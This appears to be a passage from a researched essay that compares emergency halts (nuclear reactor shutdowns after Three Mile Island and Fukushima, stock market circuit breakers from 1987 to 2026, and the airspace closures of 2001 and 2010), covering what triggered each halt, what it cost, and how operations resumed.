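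Before restarting, owners had to make their plants respond more reliably to disturbances such as the one at Three Mile Island. The halt was short because they could leave longer-term changes until after the restart. One Arkansas reactor got permission to restart on June 14, and the last of the seven got it on July 6, before electricity demand normally peaked.

### The licensing pause and the undamaged reactor

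The NRC also stopped issuing construction permits and operating licenses while it decided what to change. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny considered recommending a moratorium on construction permits, but the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority. In December 1979, President Jimmy Carter supported the NRC's pause but asked the agency to end it within six months. The NRC resumed licensing in February 1980, when it allowed low-power testing of a new reactor, and in August it granted its first full-power license since the accident.

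Reactor owners had to meet new requirements, including better training for operators and instruments that showed whether the relief valve was actually open. From August 1980, they also needed an approved emergency plan to get an operating license. State and local governments could block a plant by refusing to help prepare its plan, as critics in Congress had feared. Officials in New York later did this to the Shoreham plant on Long Island, whose owner finished building it but never ran it commercially.

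Three Mile Island's Unit 1 was much harder to restart. It was already shut down for refueling on the day of the accident and was not damaged, but the NRC ordered it to stay closed until the commissioners held a public hearing. The main question became whether its owner was fit to run a reactor, and the evidence was often unfavorable. In 1981, the NRC reported that two shift supervisors had cheated on licensing exams. The operating company was later convicted of misconduct over false leak test results at Unit 2 before the accident. Local people had also lost faith in the government. Walker cites polls in which approval of its handling of the accident fell from 69 percent in April 1979 to 32 percent in March 1980.

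By 1984, the company had replaced the executives most responsible for these failures, but there is no test of a company's trustworthiness comparable to an engineer's test of a valve. The commissioners voted 4–1 for a restart in May 1985, and Unit 1 returned to service that October, more than six years after the accident. The owner closed Unit 1 in 2019, although its license was valid until 2034, and announced plans in 2024 to reopen it.

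### Did the accident end US reactor building?

The collapse of the US nuclear industry, often blamed on Three Mile Island, began before the accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that about 40 percent of all US reactor cancellations happened before 1979. Utilities placed their last reactor order for decades in 1978, and eventually canceled every reactor ordered after 1973.

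Slower growth in demand for electricity explains much of this. Demand had grown by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, but growth slowed to around 3 percent after the oil shocks. Utilities normally aim to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30 percent more. Interest rates also reached about 20 percent around 1980, a serious problem for anyone borrowing to build a plant that would take years to finish.

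Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue instead that the Three Mile Island accident halted the growth of US nuclear power, and that 2.3 million premature deaths could have been avoided if reactors had replaced fossil fuels. But they start from a goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, and utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident.

The accident probably did more damage to plants already under construction. According to Walker, the NRC's new rules added significantly to their cost, and by early 1985 utilities had canceled 28 plants, some nearly finished. Slow demand and high interest rates also contributed. The accident may also have discouraged utilities from ordering reactors when conditions improved, but the boom of the 1960s and early 1970s had ended before the accident.

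### How Japan's reactors went offline

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake triggered the automatic shutdown of the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi. Within an hour, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. The cooling systems failed, and all three reactors melted down over the next few days.

Each of Japan's 54 reactors had to stop for a routine inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident almost none received permission to restart. Nobody ordered all of them to close. In May 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Chubu Electric to close its Hamaoka plant, which stood in an area where seismologists expected a major earthquake. He had no legal power to order this, but the company agreed. In July, the government announced that reactors would need to pass "stress tests," calculations of how far an earthquake or tsunami could exceed a plant's design before endangering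 its fuel.

Local consent was another obstacle. The law does not require it, but utilities by custom seek the agreement of the prefecture's governor and the host town before restarting a reactor, and a utility that ignored a governor would have faced a political crisis. On May 5, 2012, the last operating reactor shut down for inspection, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time since 1970. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran from July 2012 until September 2013 because the government feared power shortages around Osaka.

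The old nuclear regulator was part of the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In September 2012, the government replaced it with the more independent Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). New safety standards in July 2013 required owners to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis and install more backup power and cooling, even at existing reactors. In August 2015, Sendai 1 in southern Japan became the first reactor to restart under these standards.

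Since the accident, 15 reactors have restarted, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). The latest was Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also ran Fukushima Daiichi, needed almost 14 years to get it running again:

| Date | Event at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Unit 6 |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | TEPCO stops the reactor for a routine inspection |
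| December 2017 | The NRA finds that the design meets the new standards |
| April 2021 | The NRA bars TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failures |
| December 2023 | The NRA lifts the ban |
| Late 2025 | The governor and assembly of Niigata Prefecture support a restart |
| January 2026 | TEPCO restarts the reactor |

More than eight of those years came after the NRA approved the design. In November 2026, TEPCO postponed the restart of a second reactor there after finding a construction problem (Paraskova, 2026, *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart*).

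The slow reviews have caught at least one serious deception. In January 2026, it emerged that Chubu Electric had falsified data about how well Hamaoka could withstand earthquakes. In July, the NRA announced that the company had also tried to hide data from investigators. Chubu withdrew its application to restart two reactors in September, and its president and chairman announced their resignations. If the government had let Hamaoka reopen on Chubu's assurances, it would have relied on false evidence about the earthquake risk that had closed the plant.

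Japan's government nevertheless wants more nuclear power. *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports a target of replacing up to five reactors by the 2040s and as many as 14 by the 2050s. Storage for used fuel may become a limit sooner. Yamaguchi (2026) reported in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that the cooling pools at three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, would be full within five years.

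### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germany acted much faster than Japan, although no German reactor had been damaged. Within four days of the earthquake, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that the country's seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months during a safety review. An eighth was already offline because of technical problems.

In May 2011, the German government's reactor safety advisers reported that the country's plants were better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been. A separate ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. Parliament then barred the eight closed reactors from restarting and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. An energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine delayed the final closures until April 15, 2023. The government lost court cases and had to make payments to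 utilities because it had acted in haste.

The moratorium therefore had a deadline and a review, but the review's findings did not determine what happened next. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's government had postponed the closures only a few months before Fukushima. Many voters had never accepted that delay. A temporary halt is more likely to become permanent when a ban already has strong support.

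### Deaths from coal smoke and cold homes

Closing a reactor removes the risk of an accident there, but people still need electricity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year. Over 70 percent of this came from an estimated 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). World Nuclear News noted that German consumers also paid more for electricity, which increased most power producers' profits.

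The economists used hourly power plant records and a machine learning model to estimate the phase-out's effects. The version published in 2022 gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution deaths. It concludes that the phase-out would look worthwhile only to policymakers who greatly exaggerated how likely or how costly a nuclear accident would be.

A rough calculation supports this. If the phase-out caused 1,100 pollution deaths a year, it saved lives overall only if the reactors would otherwise have killed more than 1,100 people a year on average. That would have required an accident killing 10,000 people about every nine years, or about every 36 years if pollution deaths were only a quarter as high. This comparison leaves out the cost of evacuating people and abandoning land, which could be very large in a country as crowded as Germany.

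Such estimates are weakest in their assumptions about what Germany would have done if it had kept its reactors. Records of how existing plants operated cannot show which new plants companies would have built. If the closures encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power sooner, the long-run cost was lower than the estimates suggest. Kharecha and Sato (2019) instead estimate how many deaths Germany and Japan could have avoided by cutting coal and gas power rather than nuclear. That comparison does not show what either country would have done if its reactors had stayed open.

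In Japan, the replacement fuel was expensive, and electricity prices rose by different amounts in different regions, partly because some had depended more on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) studied how the higher prices affected deaths in cold weather. It found that people used less electricity where prices rose and that more of them died during very cold weather, presumably because they heated their homes less. It estimated about 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total would be about 4,600.

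In a summary of this work, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) compared these deaths with an estimated 1,232 from the Fukushima evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. They concluded that stopping nuclear power had probably killed more people than the accident. The abstract of the 2021 published version no longer includes this comparison.

It was also the wrong comparison for judging the halt, since closing other reactors could not save people the accident had already harmed. The relevant number is how many people would have died in further accidents if the reactors had kept running, which nobody knows. The price effect is uncertain too. Fuel prices and the value of the yen also affected electricity bills. The government was also urging people to save power, so some people would have used less heating even if prices had not changed.

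These studies still give good reason to think that long reactor closures move some of the danger elsewhere. The amount depends on what replaces the reactors and for how long. The seven American reactors that closed in May 1979 restarted within about two months, so closing them probably caused far less additional pollution than Germany's permanent closures did.

A nuclear regulator may be barred from weighing these other dangers. Two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC shut down five reactors because of an error in the software used to design their pipe supports. The commentator Jack Devanney writes that the software had underestimated the force of a major earthquake by a factor of three to six. The closures removed more than 4,000 megawatts of generating capacity, equivalent to burning about 60,000 barrels of oil a day. In the Fort Myers News-Press's *Five large nuclear power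 plants being shut down* (1979), the NRC's Harold Denton said the agency could not consider the economic and social effects of its safety decisions.

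## Automatic trading halts since the crash of 1987

Since 1988, US stock exchanges have had circuit breakers that stop the whole market when prices fall far enough, without anyone judging whether the fall is dangerous. A reactor in trouble also shuts down automatically, but after Three Mile Island and Fukushima people still had to decide whether to close other, undamaged reactors. Traders can see a market halt approaching and may sell sooner to avoid it, a problem that aircraft groundings and reactor shutdowns mostly don't have.

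### Two responses to October 1987

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. Orders overwhelmed the exchanges' systems. By the middle of the next day, trading had stopped in many individual stocks, and several options and futures exchanges had suspended business without coordinating. Traders heard rumors that some clearinghouses, which guarantee payment for trades, were running out of money. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), a committee of senior US regulators, later called this a near shutdown of the markets. Prices rallied on Tuesday afternoon, and the Dow ended the day up 6 percent.

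Hong Kong's stock exchange chose to close on Tuesday, October 20, and stayed shut for four trading days. It had last traded before New York's crash, so investors had a week of bad news to absorb when it reopened on October 26. The main share index fell by about a third that day. The government and banks also had to rescue the futures market, where many investors could not or would not pay their losses. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen if the exchange had stayed open, but the closure, much like Michigan's bank holiday in 1933, gave investors no new reason for confidence.

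Preset halts did not prevent large losses that month either. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) examined a small stock market that already had them. The halts reduced the initial loss and left fewer unmatched orders at the next day's opening, but had no effect on where prices eventually settled. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and suffered some of the largest cumulative losses.

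In January 1988, a US presidential task force led by the investment banker Nicholas Brady argued that markets would stop in a severe crash whether or not anyone planned for it. It said exchanges could agree on coordinated halts in advance or wait for "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure." The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved the first rules that October. The rules were meant to replace disorderly halts with planned ones and give people time to find out what was happening. The SEC did not expect them to stop prices from reaching a new level.

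### From points to percentages

The 1988 rules stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points (about 12 percent) below the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points (about 19 percent). Regulators had expected to review the numbers every quarter, but the exchanges did not change them as share prices rose. By July 1996, a 250-point fall was only 4.5 percent. The exchanges shortened the halts that year and raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but prices kept rising.

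The circuit breaker first stopped trading on October 27, 1997. By 2:36 p.m., the Dow had fallen 350 points, or 4.5 percent, from the previous trading day's close of 7,715.41, which triggered a 30-minute halt. The Dow reached the 550-point trigger 24 minutes after the market reopened. The second halt was supposed to last an hour, but only half an hour of the trading day remained, so the market closed early. The next day, the Dow fell again in the morning and then rallied to finish up 4.7 percent.

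The President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that the first halt had been unnecessary. The Dow had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945, the exchanges' systems were coping well, and most traders waited for the market to reopen. The false halt occurred because the trigger was set in points and had become more sensitive as the market rose. The first trigger would have needed to be about 926 points to match the original 12 percent.

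The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds in 1998 and set them much higher, which led to the opposite complaint, that they were too high. In the "Flash Crash" of May 6, 2010, the Dow dropped about 9 percent, just short of the 10 percent trigger, and rebounded within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for one cent. Regulators then approved lower thresholds based on the S&P 500, a broader index of large companies.

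| In force from | Index | First halt | Second halt | Third halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 points (12%), one hour | 400 points (19%), two hours | None |
| 1997 | Dow | 350 points (5.4%), 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%), one hour | None |
| 1998 | Dow | 10%, up to one hour | 20%, up to two hours or the rest of the day | 30%, rest of the day |
| 2013 | S&P 500 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 20%, rest of the day |

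*The percentages in brackets are what the points were worth when the exchanges proposed or adopted them.*

The current rule is easy to apply because its thresholds are calculated from the previous trading day's close. The S&P 500 closed at 2,972.37 on Friday, March 6, 2020, so on Monday the first halt (Level 1) would begin if the index fell 7 percent, to 2,764.30. Level 2 would begin at 2,585.96 and Level 3 at 2,377.90. A computer checks the index every second. Level 1 and Level 2 halts can each happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m., so that the market can still close normally at 4 p.m.

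### Why an approaching halt can speed up selling

In 1933, some governors feared that talk of a bank holiday would start a run. Subrahmanyam (1994) showed in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* how the same **magnet effect** could happen in a stock market. People who need to sell by a certain time, perhaps to pay bills, sell earlier if they think trading may stop. Their orders then arrive when there are fewer buyers, so prices move more sharply and a halt becomes more likely. Developers who expected a pause on AI training could have a similar reason to rush.

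Subrahmanyam also considered a large market and a smaller "satellite" market that the same rule would halt. Some traders move to the smaller market as the halt approaches, which makes the larger one harder to trade in. In 1914, by contrast, traders moved to New Street because the main exchange had already closed.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a magnet effect in a model where the market otherwise works perfectly. Investors in the model disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow to buy more. This is fairly safe while the market is open because they can sell if bad news arrives. They cannot sell during a halt, so a further fall could leave them unable to repay their loans. They therefore sell shares before the halt to reduce their borrowing, but the buyers are pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price.

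Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100 and pessimists think it is worth $90. If optimists own three-quarters of the wealth, the price is about $97 while the market is open. Once a halt begins, no optimist can safely borrow to hold extra shares, so the pessimists set the price at $90. If the two groups had been equally wealthy, the price would have started at about $95 and fallen less. This explains why the circuit breaker increases price swings most when pessimists own little of the wealth, a result in an earlier draft that Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found surprising.

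A 15-minute halt probably has a smaller effect than the model predicts, because the model's market stays closed until the end of the trading period. For someone with large debts, being unable to sell for the rest of the day is a much bigger risk than being unable to sell for 15 minutes. The events of October 1997 fit this explanation. Before the first halt, the Dow came within seven points of the trigger and then recovered by about 70 points, which is not what a strong magnet effect would produce. Before the second halt, which would end trading for the day, large stocks were falling by 0.10 percent a minute, compared with 0.03 percent earlier in the afternoon. The regulators thought the second trigger probably had some magnet effect but could not be sure from a single day.

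Chen and colleagues also looked for the effect in trading data from 2013 to 2020 on S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows the index. They measured how far the market was from the nearest trigger, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the distance shrank, prices swung more widely, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. These results agree with the model but do not prove it, because the market comes close to a trigger only on days with very bad news, when prices would swing widely anyway.

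Studies of limits on individual securities also disagree, according to *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015). It cited one study of US Treasury bond futures in which prices tended to turn back near the limit, and another that found a magnet effect in Korean stocks.

If the magnet effect is real, traders' fear of a halt makes steep price falls more common. Records from before a circuit breaker existed will therefore understate how often prices will fall by, say, 5 percent, and an exchange that relies on them may set the threshold too close to normal trading.

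### China's four trading days with a circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock markets. A 5 percent change in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent change would end trading for the day.

Prices fell through both thresholds on Monday, January 4, the first day of trading under the rule. After the 15-minute halt, the loss grew from 5 to 7 percent in seven minutes, according to Chen and colleagues. On Thursday, this took only one minute, and the market closed half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that night. By then, share prices had fallen 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

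The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so once the first halt began, investors knew that a small further fall would stop them from selling until the next day. An analyst quoted by DW, the German broadcaster, called the circuit breaker the main reason for Thursday's fall, because investors had already seen it close the market on Monday. The speed of the second collapse supports this view. But the circuit breaker cannot explain the whole decline, because Chinese shares fell further later in January, when it was no longer in force.

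US exchanges' rules had a similar flaw in 1997, when the two triggers were only 200 points apart and the second closed the market. China's first threshold was also low for a market that is normally very volatile. Hui Chen, an economist who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, told Vereckey that China should have set a wider band than the United States.

### Four halts in March 2020

The current US rule went unused for almost seven years. Then fear of COVID-19 triggered four Level 1 halts in eight trading days.

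| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Reopening began | Lowest point of the day | Closing fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Monday 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the halts worked. Each time, the New York Stock Exchange saw the trigger approaching and opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the halt began. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly, but some trading continued in related markets. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where S&P 500 futures trade, stopped its market manually after hearing the announcement on the call. This took about a minute, during which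 roughly 4,400 contracts traded. Options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades that had arrived after the halts began.

The working group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Price quotes became steadier after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group also found no evidence of a magnet effect, in which a nearby trigger pulls prices down to it. The index fell as much as 6.07 percent on March 11 without reaching the 7 percent trigger, and 12.18 percent on March 16 without reaching the 13 percent trigger. These two days show that the effect does not always occur, but they are too few to rule it out.

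The SEC agreed that the halts had done no apparent harm but was not convinced that they had calmed the market. Its order, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), points out that share prices are usually most volatile just after the market opens and become steadier during the morning. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, so prices might have settled anyway. On March 16, most S&P 500 stocks had not completed their opening auctions when the halt began, which left almost no earlier trading to compare with trading after the halt.

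Other researchers found mixed results. The World Federation of Exchanges found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders had held back from aggressive trading just before them, the opposite of a magnet effect. But dealers were more reluctant to trade afterward, and the gap between their buying and selling prices widened, as Investment Executive reported. In *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, Li and Yao (2023) found that the halts increased both volatility and this price gap immediately after reopening, but also increased trading, especially buying of the stocks that had fallen most. They concluded that the halts helped overall, despite making conditions worse at first.

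Li and Yao used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. This is hard to do for a market-wide halt because it stops every US stock at once, and no study could observe the same morning with trading left open. Researchers can use calmer days for comparison, but the days with halts were by definition among the worst. The World Federation of Exchanges compared stocks at the bottom of the S&P 500 with similar stocks just outside it, but the halts had stopped both groups.

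The sponsors of this research matter because the evidence leaves so much room for judgment. At the SEC's request, exchanges and the industry's self-regulator formed the working group to assess rules that the exchanges had written and operated. Its advisers came from firms including BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley. The World Federation of Exchanges is the exchanges' trade association. Li and Yao list no sponsor in their abstract. Hui Chen, an academic, saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it neared the triggers and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts.

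The evidence that the halt mechanism worked is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the market needed it. Whether a halt is worthwhile may also depend on why investors are trading. In Chen and colleagues' model, a circuit breaker can leave investors better off overall if much of their trading is irrational speculation, but it makes them worse off if they trade mostly to share risks, because it stops them from doing so when the risks are greatest.

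### Rehearsals and reopening

The exchanges had practiced trading halts before the ones in March 2020. The networks that distribute US share prices run circuit breaker tests four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two. Participants check that they can receive the messages that start and end a halt, and that they can send orders for the reopening.

Preparation for a test in 2019 revealed that the exchanges had different plans for opening on the morning after a Level 3 halt. Nobody had noticed because no Level 3 halt had ever happened. The exchanges agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, during the crash, and tested it across the industry that September. If a 20 percent fall had triggered a Level 3 halt a few months earlier, they would have had to resolve their differences overnight.

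Reopening also needs a procedure, because orders pile up during a halt. Each stock's main exchange holds an auction, collecting the waiting orders and looking for a single price at which buyers and sellers can trade. Other exchanges generally wait for that auction before resuming trading in the stock, so a 15-minute halt can last nearly half an hour for some stocks. This is a staged reopening on a very small scale, and it happens without anyone deciding whether the market is safe.

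Futures trade overnight, and before each of the three morning halts they had fallen by 5 percent, the most that CME then allowed. They could fall no further, so traders had to guess how much lower stocks would open. In October 2020, CME widened the overnight limit to 7 percent to match the first threshold for stocks. It also arranged for futures to resume trading ten minutes into a halt, five minutes before stocks can reopen, so that traders have a recent price to guide them.

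The SEC made the 2012 rules permanent in March 2022, after the New York Stock Exchange agreed to more testing and review. Designated trading firms must join at least one test a year and report any messages they cannot process. The exchanges must send the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt. They must also review the rules after any market fall of more than 5 percent, even if trading does not halt. The 6 percent fall in the S&P 500 on April 4, 2025, during a global sell-off over US tariffs, was large enough to require such a review.

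The whole system depends on the value of the S&P 500, but when the SEC approved the rules, no independent organization was calculating a backup. The index's publisher said it intended to arrange one.

### South Korea's repeated halts in 2026

In March 2025, Istanbul's exchange halted trading after police detained the city's mayor. Pakistan's exchange did the same in April, as the US tariffs drove down share prices around the world. South Korea's trading halts have since become the most heavily tested.

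Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes South Korea's rule. If the main share index, the KOSPI, stays more than 8 percent below its previous close for over a minute, trading stops for 20 minutes, followed by a 10-minute auction. A 15 percent fall triggers the same halt again, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. The one-minute wait reduces the chance that a momentary price error will stop trading.

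The KOSPI triggered six halts before 2026 and five more that year by June 26, according to Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported that on November 6 the exchange activated a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year. Trading stopped three minutes after the market opened, following a fall in American technology shares.

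Prices have moved in different directions after these halts. On March 9, the KOSPI recovered some of its losses and was down about 6.5 percent by mid-afternoon, according to The Financial News (2026). On June 23, it kept falling after trading resumed and was soon down nearly 10 percent, according to DSIJ's *KOSPI Trading Halted for 20 Minutes*. The price changes on these two days don't show what effect the halts had.

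Percentage thresholds can also become outdated, as the Korean experience shows. Unlike the American point triggers of the 1990s, they adjust automatically as share prices rise, but they do not adjust when prices become more volatile. Chen recommends setting thresholds according to a market's normal volatility and looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on prices alone. That would probably prevent some unnecessary halts. But officials would need time to judge the evidence, whereas the American rule stopped the market within about a second of its opening on March 16, 2020.

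## Closing airspace in 2001 and 2010

The people who cleared US airspace on September 11, 2001 had no preset threshold to follow, unlike a stock market circuit breaker, and the manager who gave the order was on his first day in the job. In April 2010, European authorities closed much of Europe's airspace for about six days under an existing rule to avoid volcanic ash completely. They had to agree on a new rule before they could fully reopen it.

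### The order to land

At about 8:25 a.m. on September 11, air traffic controllers in Boston realized that hijackers had taken over American Airlines flight 11. It hit the World Trade Center at 8:46, but some controllers were still looking for it several minutes later. Managers began stopping other flights only after a second plane hit at 9:03. Boston's control center halted departures from every airport in its area. At 9:05, New York's center closed its airspace to all aircraft, including those passing through.

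The FAA's Command Center in Herndon, Virginia, where Ben Sliney was the new operations manager, issued the national orders. At 9:25, while executives at FAA headquarters were still discussing a nationwide ban on takeoffs, the Command Center ordered one. At 9:42, it learned from news reports that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and Sliney told controllers to land every aircraft at the nearest airport. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, called this order unprecedented.

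Sliney told a 9/11 Commission hearing (2004) that he believed he had the authority to give both orders. He saw the ban on takeoffs as a larger version of the regional bans already in force, and his staff had suggested landing every plane. Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy head, agreed that Sliney had the authority, because the Command Center stopped takeoffs on a smaller scale every day.

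Requests for military help went much more slowly that morning because they had to go through headquarters. At 9:36, controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters to intercept United Airlines Flight 93, which hijackers had seized eight minutes earlier. The Command Center replied that people much higher up had to decide. At 9:49, it raised the question with headquarters again. Nobody there had made the request by the time the plane crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03.

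A less drastic precaution also failed. At 9:16, 12 minutes before the hijackers took over United 93, Boston asked the Command Center to warn pilots nationwide to secure their cockpits. Sliney testified that the request never reached him, and the Commission found no evidence that the Command Center sent any such warning.

The military had a standby plan, SCATANA, for taking control of US airspace, but had designed it for an attack by Soviet bombers. Controllers would have switched off navigation aids so that enemy pilots could not use them, which would have endangered airliners trying to land. General Ralph Eberhart, who headed North American air defense, said the military's radars could not have kept thousands of aircraft apart. Around 11 a.m., he put into effect a modified plan that left the navigation aids on and the FAA in control, and let police and medical flights continue.

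### Landing 4,500 aircraft and reopening the airports

About 4,500 aircraft were in the air when Sliney gave the order to land. The earlier ban on takeoffs had kept that number from growing. Controllers directed the airborne planes to nearby airports, and by 12:16 p.m. only military and essential emergency flights remained. On average, about one plane landed every two seconds for two and a half hours, and nobody reported an accident.

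Many flights from Europe had too little fuel to turn back. Canada accepted more than 200 diverted flights, even though officials could not rule out hijackers on board. Gander, a town of about 10,000 people in Newfoundland, received 38 airliners carrying more than 6,500 people. Without Canada's help, the United States would have had to let many of these planes in.

The halt did not stop any of the four hijacked planes, which had all taken off by 8:42. The order to land was still reasonable, because nobody knew how many hijackers there were. Controllers had already received a false report that American 11 was still flying, and soon wrongly suspected a Delta flight from Boston.

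Sliney's order gave no condition for resuming flights. Belger said that FAA headquarters began working on that problem in the early afternoon, once the planes were down. Airliners began flying again on September 13, as individual airports showed that they met new security rules. The FAA, which had allowed passengers to carry four-inch knives, now banned all knives. Reagan National Airport, very close to the White House and the Pentagon, stayed closed until October 4, by which time Congress had approved financial aid for the airlines. Private pilots faced restrictions around major cities for longer.

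The FAA also set up direct telephone lines between its control centers and the military, but some people still did not know what they were allowed to do. In 2004, an unidentified plane flew toward New York City, where Sliney was by then managing air traffic. The military asked whether he was requesting fighters, and he did not know whether he could. By the time officials confirmed that he had the authority, the plane had passed Manhattan. It turned out to be on a civilian photography flight.

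### Why any ash meant no flying

Volcanic ash is made of tiny fragments of rock and glass. It can scratch an airplane's windows until pilots cannot see through them, and it can melt inside a jet engine and stick to cooler parts, which may stop the engine. In 1982, all four engines of a British Airways 747 failed in an ash cloud over Indonesia. The crew restarted enough of them to land, but had to look through a narrow strip of undamaged side window. Ash also stopped all four engines of a KLM flight over Alaska in 1989, according to slides hosted by HAW Hamburg (2012), a German university.

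The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, advised pilots to avoid ash completely. Nine centers worldwide track ash clouds so that airlines can route flights around them. Avoiding ash usually causes little disruption because most eruptions affect areas with few flights.

On April 14, 2010, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began erupting explosively under a glacier, and the jet stream carried very fine ash toward Europe. Calm weather kept the ash over some of the world's busiest airspace. Andrew Haines, chief executive of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, said in a statement (CAA, 2010) that the international guidance had assumed there would be room to fly around ash.

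At noon on April 15, Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, stopped clearing flights to enter the contaminated airspace. Many other European countries imposed similar restrictions. The guidance made no distinction between a trace of ash and a dense cloud, so nobody had to show that the ash was thick enough to damage an engine. In a briefing written in May 2010, the CAA (2016) acknowledged that this zero-ash limit "was not based on hard scientific evidence."

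Authorities relied heavily on a computer model run by the Met Office, Britain's weather service. The model used information about the eruption and the weather to predict where the ash would go and how dense it would be. Six ground-based lasers and a research aircraft carrying instruments confirmed there was ash over Britain. But more accurate measurements could not justify reopening the airspace as long as no amount of ash was acceptable.

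Airlines canceled about 100,000 flights, and European law required them to look after stranded passengers. *Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles* (Gislason, Hassenkam and colleagues, 2011) cites estimates that the disruption affected 10 million travelers and caused losses of €1.5 billion to €2.5 billion.

### Agreeing on a new limit in five days

Airlines grew angry and sent up their own planes to show that flying was safe. According to the aviation journalist David Learmount, quoted in BTNews (2011), the airlines reported no problems, but Airbus pointed out that their planes had no equipment for sampling the ash. A plane's undamaged return is little help in determining a safe ash level if nobody knows how much ash it flew through.

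On Sunday, April 18, a British Airways 747 without passengers flew from Heathrow to Cardiff along a route where the research aircraft had already measured the ash. Engineers examined its engines before and after the flight. The CAA (2010) said that this flight, unlike the other test flights in the news, allowed it to relate ash density to engine damage. But one flight could provide little evidence about a rare kind of engine failure.

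Since Friday, the CAA had been holding conference calls with regulators, scientists, airlines and manufacturers. Regulators needed the engine makers to agree, because the makers knew most about what their engines could tolerate. On Sunday, the engine makers asked for more data. On Monday, European transport ministers agreed to divide the airspace into three zones according to the amount of ash, although the manufacturers had not yet accepted a limit.

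The engine makers agreed on Tuesday afternoon. The CAA's board met 45 minutes later and adopted a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic meter of air. British airspace reopened at 10 p.m. Three of the first flights into Heathrow reported a smell of sulfur, a sign that they had flown through or near ash.

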